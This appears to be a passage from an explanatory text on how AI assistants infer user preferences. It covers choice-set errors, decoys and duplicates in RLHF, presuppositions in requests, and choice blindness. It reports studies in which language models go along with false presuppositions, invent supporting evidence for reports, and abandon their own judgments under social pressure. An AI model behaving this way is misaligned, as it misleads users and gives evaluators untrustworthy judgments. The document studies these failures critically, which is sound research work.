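A user who does not want it gives the same pair of answers with the same probability, s + (1 − s) × 0.12 × 0.88. The flip is therefore no evidence about her wish, and the posterior should stay at the prior. Two matching answers can't come from someone who merely follows the wording, so the assistant need not discount them for that possibility.

Most users won't put up with being asked everything twice. A designer can instead write two wordings for each type of question and show them to different users at random, which lets the designer estimate *s* without asking anyone extra questions. On the same assumptions, *s* is the share of people who say yes to the favourable wording minus the share who say yes to the other. If 60 percent accept an offer under the favourable wording and 43 percent under the other, *s* is 0.17, and a single yes to the favourable wording raises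 the probability that the user wants the option from 0.50 to 0.77 instead of 0.88.

The two wordings in each pair have to be equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair. They reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second adds a criterion. Sher and McKenzie's stricter standard also applies. If one wording lets the user infer a fact about the option, the assistant should include that fact in both versions before treating a changed answer as noise.

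Some answers will also change when the wording stays the same, so the designer needs to repeat some questions exactly to get a baseline. For professional raters, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They treat two ratings as consistent if they differ by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale and inconsistent if they differ by more than 30, but advise basing these limits on how much attentive people's ratings vary on clear cases.

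Testing several pairs of wordings for each type of question is safer than testing one. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) used a language model to simulate a customer choosing a flight, and put the word "only" before a price in 1,024 versions of the same question. In the original wording, the word raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. The effect vanished when "costs" was changed to "is priced at", and it reversed in 429 other versions. People may respond more consistently than a simulated customer, but a designer who tests a single pair could still mistake a quirk of that pair for a general effect.

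Passing the check doesn't make an answer correct, since a false belief about what is in the packs can survive any rewording.

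## Working out which options the person had

A purchase is evidence of what a shopper wants only when compared with the other things they could have bought. The likelihood in the standard formula divides by a sum over the choice set, so a mistake about that set changes the result even when the purchase, the prior and β are correct.

If the peanut shopper noticed only the flashy pack, as in the original version by Freedman and colleagues, her real choice set contains only that pack. She buys it with probability 1 whatever she wants, so the purchase isn't evidence for either hypothesis, and the posterior stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.88.

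Suppose she did see both packs, but the shop's database lists the plain one twice, under two product codes. A shopper who likes flashy packs buys the flashy one with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2) = 0.79, and one who wants value does so with probability 1 / (1 + 2 × 7.39) = 0.06. The posterior rises to 0.93, although the assistant has learned nothing new about her, because the formula counts the second listing as another option she turned down. With ten listings of the plain pack the posterior is 0.97, and with more it approaches 0.98, the same value a second independent purchase would have given. If the database lists the flashy pack twice instead, the posterior falls to 0.81.

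### How the real and assumed options can differ

Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error *choice set misspecification*. They classify it by how the set the robot assumes differs from the set the person really had, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option across both sets. They also measure how much worse the robot does under each class of error.

| Class | The assumed set, compared with the real one | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
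|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Has all the real options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Has all the real options and some extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because an option the person lacked can't be in a subset of the options she had. A shopper who wants value but notices only the flashy pack is a case of B2. If she likes flashy packs, the same oversight is a case of A2, and the assistant's conclusion happens to be correct.

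The losses come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in one corner, some squares contain lava, and reaching the opposite corner earns 2 points. The simulated person knows the penalties for lava and for each step, and demonstrates the best route in her choice set. The robot sees the route, infers the two penalties using its own assumed set, and plans its own route. *Regret* is how much worse it does than a robot given the person's real choice set. It can be negative, since a wrong assumption sometimes makes the robot more confident of something true. The researchers drew six random pairs of sets per class on each grid, for 24 runs per class.

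The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often left the robot's behaviour unchanged. The averages differ because of a few bad runs. The worst run in B3 had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of that class's average. The maximum was 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, which Freedman and colleagues explain with a theorem. If the person would demonstrate the same route with either of two sets of options, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. If each mismatch is also as likely as its reverse, the average regret is zero. The second condition is unlikely to hold for a shopping assistant, because one that reads the full catalogue will nearly always assume too many options rather than too few.

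### How the robot comes to believe the opposite

In one B3 example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route she turned down, and it wrongly believes she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. Of the routes the robot considers, hers is the longest and crosses the most lava, so it infers that she likes long routes and lava.

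The robot is applying Bayes' rule correctly here. Under the person's true reward function, her route is the worst on the robot's list and therefore the least likely choice. Under the same function with its signs reversed, her route is the best on the list and the most likely choice, so each such demonstration moves probability from the true function to the reversed one.

Freedman and colleagues place this worst case in B3 because in B2 the robot's list also includes the options the person saw and rejected, and at least some of those are worse than what she chose. They note that this requires her to have had more than one option. The peanut shopper noticed only one pack, so she rejected nothing. Her case belongs to B2, but the assistant's estimate still moves towards the taste she doesn't have.

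They also built a fifth grid around a plausible human habit. People tend to hear "goal" as "the place where you finish", so the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among others, so its list included one more route, which avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. Nobody had hidden this route from the person, but she didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot inferred that she had considered the lava-free route and rejected it. This one omission led to a regret of 0.666 and an entropy change of −0.614, meaning that the robot was also less certain than it would have been with the right choice set.

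Freedman and colleagues suggest from these results that a designer unsure of the choice set should assume a large one, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The A2 half of this argument is weak, because an average of −0.04 over 24 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.49, is indistinguishable from zero. The remaining reason to assume a large set is to avoid B3, and assuming a larger set does not help in the case of the shopper who saw only one pack.

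These are toy environments from 2020, with simulated people and mostly random choice sets, and the researchers planned more realistic tests. Nobody seems to have published a test of the five classes on real people. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause, 2025) addresses a closely related problem in recommender systems, where a user may pick an item because she likes it or because it was the best one on the screen. Models that account for the displayed options can separate the two. In Krause's experiments, though, the existing models inferred preferences well only when their assumptions about how people choose were correct, so knowing the choice set is not enough.

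### Duplicates and decoys

The Boltzmann formula makes one such assumption, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. When one option's probability is divided by another's, the sum over the choice set cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proves that the formula and IIA imply each other if the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their value and better options are always more likely. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. The function that turns differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and only an exponential function does that. So a designer who finds IIA implausible for some set of options has to give up the formula for that set.

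IIA is implausible whenever options resemble each other. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The formula predicts that a person goes left half the time. Adding two more routes on the right that barely differ from the original right-hand route lowers that prediction to a quarter, though the left route hasn't changed. Language models have the same problem with paraphrases. In an example from Pitis, a model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are rewordings of one another. The formula gives those ten a combined probability of about 91 percent and the other answer about 9 percent.

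A standard fix is the *nested logit* model, which sorts similar options into groups. It models a choice between groups, then a choice within the chosen group, with a separate β for each step. If β is 2 between groups and 20 within them, listing the plain peanuts twice gives a posterior of 0.89, close to the correct 0.88. But somebody has to decide which options count as similar. Most shoppers would treat two listings of the same peanuts from different sellers as duplicates, but a shopper who is avoiding one of the sellers would not.

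Grouping doesn't help with *decoys*, which are options added to make another one look good. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an example from the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, in which people choose between money and a nice pen. Adding a much poorer pen draws people towards the nice one, whereas adding a duplicate would take choices away from it. The nested model can't represent this effect, because if people choose by fixed valuations, a new option can only take choices away from the others. So when a user chooses something shown next to an obviously worse version of it, that choice is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that random noise can't account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice, and that accurate inference needs richer models of their limits.

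### When a reversal is reasonable

A new option can also change someone's choice for good reasons. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers the omelette to the fish. Then the waiter mentions that there are oysters too, and she orders the fish, because she infers that a kitchen that serves oysters probably knows how to handle seafood. An assistant that treated her switch as noise would miss that she prefers fish to an omelette when the fish is good.

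A longer menu can also change what a choice means. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. Both times, she wants as much cake as she can have without taking the biggest piece. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. She might be delighted if a host handed her the large slice, so an assistant that chose on her behalf and served her usual slice could be copying her manners and giving her less cake than she would like.

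One reply is that the options need fuller descriptions. "The medium slice, when it is the largest" and "the medium slice, when a larger one remains" are different options, and the inconsistency disappears once the designer records them separately. This is good advice up to a point, since "largest on offer" is easy to record. But if the designer adds a new feature to explain every reversal, no one will ever appear inconsistent, and the assistant will no longer be able to recognise a mistake.

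Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) concludes that judging whether a set of choices is consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Armstrong and Mindermann later reached a similar result about reward functions. When a user's choice changes after a new option is added, the assistant should therefore consider what she learned from the option or what it changed for her before attributing the switch to a decoy effect.

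### Third options in RLHF

RLHF pools comparisons from many people, which creates further ways for an extra option to distort the result. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60 percent of people like one kind of answer and 40 percent like another. Each person chooses among three answers, two of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two, so each of those gets 30 percent of the choices and the less popular kind gets 40 percent. A reward model that assumes IIA reproduces these shares by giving the less popular kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3) = 0.29. If people see one answer of each kind, the same model gets the order right.

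The error is most likely when the language model already produces mostly popular answers, because those answers then compete with one another. For three answers per question, Xu and colleagues' general condition implies that the reward model favors the minority's preferred kind of answer whenever the majority is smaller than (1 + q) / 3, where q is the share of generated answers that are of the popular kind. At q = 0.9, this happens even with a majority of 63 percent.

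They also trained real reward models on answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The simulated annotators chose the more informative answers, written by GPT-4, about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of tests. When each training question came with three GPT-4 answers and one concise answer from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50 percent, although the annotators still chose GPT-4 answers about as often. The experiment used one prompt, a small model, and annotators simulated by GPT-4, but the failure follows from the arithmetic above.

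Using pairs does not always prevent reversals. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, consider five people choosing a favourite colour. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so RLHF favours blue. Now add green. The first two people rank red, green, blue, and the other three rank blue, red, green. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. But standard RLHF ranks options by their average win rate over all pairs, and the wins are now as follows:

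| Colour | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 against blue, 5 against green | 7 |
| Blue | 3 against red, 3 against green | 6 |
| Green | 0 against red, 2 against blue | 2 |

Red comes out ahead. The researchers reproduced this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons. With two colours, the trained model almost always answered blue, and with three it almost always answered red.

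In voting theory, IIA requires that a group's preference between blue and red not depend on what its members think of green. This differs from the IIA that Xu and colleagues discuss. They object that reward models assume IIA about individual people, who don't conform to it. Green stands directly below red in all five rankings, which makes it what voting theorists call a *clone* of red. This weakens the case for red as a compromise, which is that nobody ranks it last while two people rank blue last. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates clones with a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, and notes that one could count the floors of a restaurant as separate options. If red and green are two floors of the Chinese restaurant and blue is the Indian one, three of the five people want Indian food, but the Chinese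 restaurant wins because its floors are counted separately.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the average win rate with a voting rule called a *maximal lottery*. It picks the option that beats every other head to head, if one exists, and otherwise chooses at random with suitable odds. In their experiment it gave blue both times. The rule counts only how many people prefer each option, so a narrow majority that barely cares defeats a large minority that cares a great deal. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) keep the usual method but give less weight to options that closely resemble others. They prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the learned rewards. The method needs a measure of similarity, and their practical test used one prompt, with language models as annotators.

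The colour reversal comes from pooling people who disagree, so one person with a steady ranking would not produce it. The reversal can still affect her if her assistant starts from a reward model trained on everyone's data.

### Why pairs cannot show how options are related

Xu and colleagues' reward models failed with larger sets, but showing people two options at a time also has a drawback, because pairs leave out information about which options appeal to the same people.

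Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a survey offers "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people choose between two options at a time, every pair splits evenly, since they choose between "cat" and "feline" at random. Now suppose the survey offers "rabbit" instead of "feline", and people like the three animals equally on average, with their liking for one unrelated to their liking for the others. Every pair again splits evenly. The results differ only when people choose among all three options. "Dog", "cat" and "feline" then get 50, 25 and 25 percent, while "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" get a third each.

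In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove this for a general model in which people's valuations follow a normal distribution and can be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same results when people choose between any two. If people instead pick the best of three, the results determine both the averages and the correlations, except for a shift and a change of scale that don't affect any choice.

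Correlations let an assistant predict what a user thinks of options she has never seen. The researchers tested this by giving each model a person's ranking of four options and having it predict which of two others the person would prefer. In artificial data with strong correlations and no average favourite, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 percent of the time, while the ordinary Boltzmann model and a correlated model trained on pairs did no better than guessing, at 50 percent. The gains on real data were much smaller. The best-of-three model was right 68 percent of the time on one sushi dataset, against 66 percent for the Boltzmann model, and the two were within about a point of each other on jokes and films. The correlated model trained on pairs did worse than the Boltzmann model on every real dataset, so a richer model can predict less accurately than a simpler one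 if it lacks the right training data.

Correlations matter more when the assistant has to decide what to offer. The best two-item sushi menu under the Boltzmann model was fatty tuna and tuna, which largely please the same people. Under the best-of-three model, it was tuna and sea urchin, which is divisive but tends to appeal to people who care less for tuna. The same problem arises when an assistant offers a user three drafts, because two near-identical drafts add little more choice than one.

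Best-of-three questions take more effort to answer, and the number of answers needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. They also need a model that allows for correlation, because analyzing the answers with the ordinary formula recreates the failure that Xu and colleagues found.

### Hiding, adding and duplicating options

Anyone who controls the list of options can exploit these errors. A merchant can hide the plain peanuts from a shopper and let her assistant assume she saw the whole catalogue. Two purchases of the flashy pack then raise the assistant's posterior to 0.98, when it should still be 0.50. If the merchant shows her only bad options while the assistant believes good ones were available, the assistant may infer the opposite of her taste, as in B3.

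Adding options works in two ways. A worse version of the merchant's product can serve as a decoy for the shopper, and it can also raise the product's average win rate in a system that scores options as standard RLHF does. Listing a rival's product ten times makes every purchase of the merchant's own look like a stronger preference. And if an assistant picks among equally good listings with the Boltzmann formula, a seller with ten listings out of eleven gets 91 percent of the sales. Procaccia and colleagues point out that robustness to duplicates protects against accidents as well as manipulation, and a catalogue full of resellers will contain plenty of accidental ones. (How shops arrange their pages for AI buyers is a separate matter, covered under "Choosing for a user where others arrange the options".)

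### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to record the full list of options the person was shown, including its order and any duplicates, along with what she chose. None of the corrections above is possible without this record. It is easy to keep when the assistant made the list, but harder for a purchase in a physical shop. It also shows only what appeared on the screen, which may include options she overlooked. The peanut shopper had the plain pack in front of her but never noticed it, and the person in the goal example could have taken the lava-free route but never considered it.

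An assistant that doesn't know what the shopper noticed can keep several hypotheses about her choice set. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that she never notices the plain pack. One flashy purchase raises the probability that she likes flashy packs from 0.50 to only 0.63, the same as with the preselected pack in the earlier section on defaults. After 10 such purchases it falls to 0.56, and after 52 it is back at 0.50. More purchases of the same kind will never settle what she wants. A shopper who sees both packs should occasionally pick the one she likes less, so an unbroken run of flashy purchases suggests that she sees only the flashy pack.

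The assistant can point out the plain pack. If she looks at both and still buys the flashy one, that single purchase counts as full evidence that she prefers it. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person. As with other ambiguities, asking is worthwhile only when the hypotheses would lead the assistant to recommend different purchases. The assistant can't keep track of every possible choice set, since 20 products allow more than a million, so the designer has to pick a few likely ones, such as "everything on the first screen" or "only the brands she has bought before".

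If the shopper comes home with a brand that wasn't on the assistant's list of options, the list was wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on some safe default behaviour. But a surprising choice can reveal only missing options. If the list contains everything the person had and more, which is what their advice to assume a large set brings about, no choice will reveal the error. A designer who follows that advice needs another way to check the list.

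Pitis suggests testing the IIA assumption by checking whether the odds between two options change when other options are added or removed. The test needs many choices from varied menus, which a service with many users can collect more easily than an assistant with one. A change in the odds shows that the formula is wrong for those options, but not whether the cause was a duplicate, a decoy or something the user learned from the menu.

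For a single user, the assistant can show what it has inferred. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options, then confirm or edit short statements of what the model would infer from that choice. Their corrections guide the next fit of the model. A shopper who reads "you prefer flashy packaging" can reply that she hadn't seen another pack, which no purchase record would show. The method relies on her noticing that the statement is wrong, but she may believe it because it is worded confidently.

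## Checking what a request or a summary takes for granted

A sentence can take a claim for granted without stating it, which makes the claim easier to miss than one stated outright. Someone who asks "Which dose of vitamin C cures a cold?" hasn't said that vitamin C cures colds, but the question only makes sense if some dose does. Linguists call such a claim a *presupposition*. Presuppositions in a user's request can mislead an assistant, and presuppositions in the assistant's own questions and summaries can mislead the user.

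### How a listener comes to accept a presupposition

The classic account is the philosopher David Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), which compares a conversation to a baseball game. A conversation has a score, which includes everything the speakers are currently taking for granted. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking doesn't change the count to four, but the score of a conversation tends to change to fit what someone says. If someone says that all of Fred's children are asleep, and nobody had mentioned any children, the listeners now take it for granted that Fred has some.

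Lewis calls this *accommodation*. If a remark requires a presupposition that isn't yet in place, making the remark puts that presupposition in place, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. Von Fintel (2011), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, says the adjustment happens "quietly and without fuss".

Accommodation saves time. A colleague can say "my sister is picking me up" without first establishing that she has a sister, and a cooperative listener adds the sister to what he knows. But a listener can also take in false claims this way. Lewis mentions debaters who each try to get the other to grant parts of their case.

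On this account, a listener's silence counts as consent, even though it may not reflect what she believes. Lewis allows that people may only pretend to take something for granted, for the sake of argument. The MIT lecture notes *Lewis* also raise the question, still unclear, of whether accommodation only fills gaps in people's beliefs or can also make them give up beliefs they already held. If it mostly fills gaps, the risk is greatest where the listener has no settled view. Users often have no settled view of their own wishes, since they may form a preference only when somebody asks.

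An assistant can't find presuppositions by looking for a few suspicious words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists definite descriptions ("the cure"), names, sentences of the form "it was X who did it" and several other triggers, and calls these only a small sample.

### Presupposed facts and presumed wishes

A sentence can also make a *presumption about wishes*, taking for granted what somebody wants or has chosen. An assistant does this when it asks, "Since you want the premium plan, shall I bill you monthly or yearly?"

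The vitamin question and the billing question both take something for granted in the same way. If a user asserts that vitamin C cures colds, the assistant has an obvious occasion to consider whether it does. If she asks for the dose instead, a direct answer has to be a dose, and the assistant can object only by declining to answer the question as put. Similarly, both answers offered in the billing question accept the premium plan. A user who was asked "Do you want the premium plan?" would consider whether it was worth the price. Here she considers how often to pay, and her reply of "monthly" is recorded as if she had chosen the plan.

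An assistant can look up whether vitamin C cures colds, but only the user's own words and actions can show whether she wants the premium plan. Lewis also describes situations in which one person has authority over another, so that saying something is permitted makes it permitted. A user has similar authority over her own plans, so if she says "since I'm taking the premium plan", she has more or less settled the matter. The assistant doesn't have that authority, so it can't settle the matter by saying "since you're taking the premium plan".

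Even a user's own statement may rest on a false belief. If she is taking the premium plan because she wrongly thinks the basic one has no phone support, the assistant should tell her that it does before processing the order.

### False presuppositions in users' requests

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how often models challenge false claims that users take for granted. They collected about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge, and wrote five versions of a request about each, varying how strongly the request took the claim for granted. They gave these requests to six models from 2025, with reasoning (text that a model writes before answering) either on, reduced or off. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, and its verdicts closely matched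 those of three human annotators on a sample of 397.

With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, averaged over the five strengths, either agreeing with them or giving neutral answers. Reasoning raised accuracy over all claims by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

The table shows the share of false claims that three of the models challenged with reasoning turned on. The example claim is that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, which is false.

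| Strength | What the user does | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether it does | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| Mild | Says she has heard so, and asks for more | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| Unequivocal | Calls it widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| Writing request | Mentions credible sources, and asks for help with an article confirming it | 50% | 61% | 70% |
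| Writing demand | Orders a full report confirming it | 30% | 63% | 59% |

When the claims were true, stronger wording made most models more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 80 to 91 percent. Models agree more with a more insistent user whether she is right or wrong, although her insistence is evidence of what she believes, not of whether it is true.

The last two rows also change the task. Someone who orders a report confirming a claim may want a one-sided text, perhaps to practise for a debate, so the drop there reflects both accommodation and instruction-following. Across the first three rows, which are a cleaner comparison, the share of false claims that each of the six models challenged fell by 8 to 15 points.

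Reasoning also affected the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate on both true and false claims. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, improved from 55 to 67 percent on false claims but fell from 77 to 70 percent on true ones, so part of its gain came from disagreeing more often.

Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57 percent of cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning text, and in most of those it made small factual errors while gathering support and carried them into a confident conclusion. In 43 percent, the model selected favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misstated facts. About 12 percent of the answers contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report. An evaluator with access to the reasoning text can therefore look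 for doubts that the model left out of its answer.

The models might not have known the facts. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* with questions in German about where four political parties stood before the 2024 European election. They asked each model directly whether a party held a position, wording the question both positively and negatively. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which it did not want to do.

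When asked loaded questions, GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition in 41 percent of its answers and rejected it in 38 percent, and the rest were unclear. Mistral 7B accepted it in 64 percent and rejected it in 10 percent. Llama 3 8B accepted it in 31 percent and rejected it in 21 percent, and nearly half its answers were unclear.

Ignorance explains only some of this. The researchers asked each model every question three times. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the corresponding false presupposition all three times for only 53 percent of the loaded questions. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes the same problem in medicine, where models went along with illogical requests despite having the knowledge to challenge them.

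Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people's reluctance to embarrass each other by disagreeing. GPT-4o answered 90 percent of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 64 percent when it was no. This fits their explanation, but also a simple bias towards "yes". Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, also draw on how people converse to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

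The researchers in the political study collected answers to loaded questions with *true* presuppositions but did not analyse them, so it is unknown how often the models wrongly objected, which matters for any remedy. GPT-4o also rejected claims about the far-right AfD more often than expected from its knowledge, which suggests that it sometimes objected because the subject was controversial rather than because it recognised an error.

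### Choices people never made

People often don't notice when someone misreports their choices back to them, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped some of the choices. The participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained choices they hadn't made.

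In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. After half of these choices, they were shown one answer, told it was the one they had picked, and asked why. Four times per person, it was the one they had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unnoticed or at least unmentioned.

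In one pair, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this rejected answer as specific and accurate.

The headline figure overstates how many people behaved like this. Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications by which answer they drew on, and checked the results.

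| Content of the justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is not the answer they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications defended the swapped-in answer in identifiable terms. A third gave reasons that fitted the original choice, so something of that choice had survived even though the person did not object. Nine people who had objected to none of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91 percent therefore measures how rarely people speak up, not how many changed their minds.

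The measure is also imprecise. All 18 objections came from 11 people, so the trials are not independent, and the published range of 86 to 94 percent is probably too narrow. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close or people weren't reading carefully. They also could not see the two answers side by side when they explained their choice. People seem to notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In earlier work that Wu cites, participants noticed a third to a half of the time when experimenters reversed their answers on moral questions.

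The result doesn't directly show a problem with RLHF data, although Wu presents it that way. The experimenters made the swaps after people had chosen, which ordinary rating platforms don't do, so we can't infer from the study how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. The study more closely resembles a case where an assistant tells its user "you preferred the shorter draft, so I've continued in that style" and takes her silence as agreement.

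The standard formula gives a sense of how little that silence is worth. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.50 chance that she preferred the shorter draft. If she did, she has no reason to object. If she didn't, assume she objects 9 percent of the time, as in Wu's study. After she says nothing, the posterior is

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.91) = 0.52

If she would object half the time, which is the upper end of what the studies on moral questions found, it is 0.67. If she had actually chosen between the two drafts, it would have risen to 0.88, at the usual β of 2.

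A false summary can also change the preference it misreports. Wu cites experiments in which people were wrongly told which faces they had chosen, and their later choices followed what they had been told. In other experiments, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. An assistant that misreads its user may therefore change what she wants, and she may then sincerely confirm the mistake.

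### Telling language models what they chose

Developers sometimes use language models in place of human raters, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models from eight providers. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The next message calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer better. Nine models accepted this false claim about their choice at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. The model's choice and reasons were still in the conversation, which made the test easier.

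Wu then repeated the test with only the choices, leaving out the reasons. DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest increase in acceptance, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, but it was not typical. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, fell in one, and stayed near zero in six. The result still gives designers a reason to keep a user's stated reasons next to her choices, since a model that sees only the choice has less to check a later claim against.

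Social pressure had a much larger effect, and could make a model give up its choice even when the message stated that choice correctly. The message then said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Median acceptance was 91.4 percent across thirteen models (a coding error had spoiled this condition for the other two).

Whether it should have held out depends on its job. These comparisons had no verified right answer, and an assistant trying to match a user's taste should change its view when she says which draft she likes. The same behaviour is a serious fault in a model that is supposed to judge independently. (How training on user ratings can encourage it is a matter for "Removing the reward for changing the user".)

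### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment tested how much damage wrong labels would do if they got into the data. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the reward for the preferred answer and the reward for the rejected one, and swapping 33 percent halved the larger model's. Yet swapping 10 percent lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points, and swapping 30 percent lowered it by 4.5.

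This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose people choose the better of two answers 88 percent of the time, and someone then swaps 30 percent of the labels. The better answer still wins in

0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.65

of the comparisons. The reward gap shrinks from 2 to about 0.6, but the better answer stays ahead, and accuracy only measures which one is ahead. Random swaps reverse the order on average only when they affect more than half the labels.

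Swaps did far more harm when they were concentrated on close comparisons. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model's preferences flipped on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent after the same number of random swaps. If people overlook misreported choices mainly when they hardly cared which option they chose, real errors could also be concentrated on close comparisons. The human study didn't test whether they do. In the test on language models, the models did accept misattribution more often when their preferences were "weak", but Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's label, which is a poor measure of how sure the model was.

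Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with an uncorrupted model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and reached zero at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information. At every level of corruption, the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to pick from, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score. A rising score is therefore not evidence that a reward model works. These results come from one dataset and models much smaller than those in commercial use, and Wu did not run full reinforcement learning.

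### Extracting the presupposition and testing it

The usual remedy is for the assistant to list what the request takes for granted, check each item, and answer based on what it finds. For the vitamin question, it would identify the assumption that some dose of vitamin C cures a cold and find that this is false. The assistant should say so, and should also say what does relieve the symptoms, because the user presumably has a cold and wants to feel better.

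Before sending a draft, the assistant also checks it for presumptions about what the user wants. For example, "Since you want the premium plan, shall I bill you monthly or yearly?" presupposes that the user wants the premium plan, so the assistant searches the conversation for where she said so. If she didn't, it asks which plan she wants, gives the prices, and leaves billing for later.

Checking facts is harder, and doing it badly can make answers worse. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared several versions of this remedy with simply answering the question, across four sets of questions and models from several families. It scored each answer from 1 to 5, giving high scores for clearly correcting a false presupposition or for answering an ordinary question without raising spurious objections. In almost all settings,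 the methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions.

What matters overall is how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions that people had put to a chatbot and found false presuppositions in about 13. They then weighted the scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

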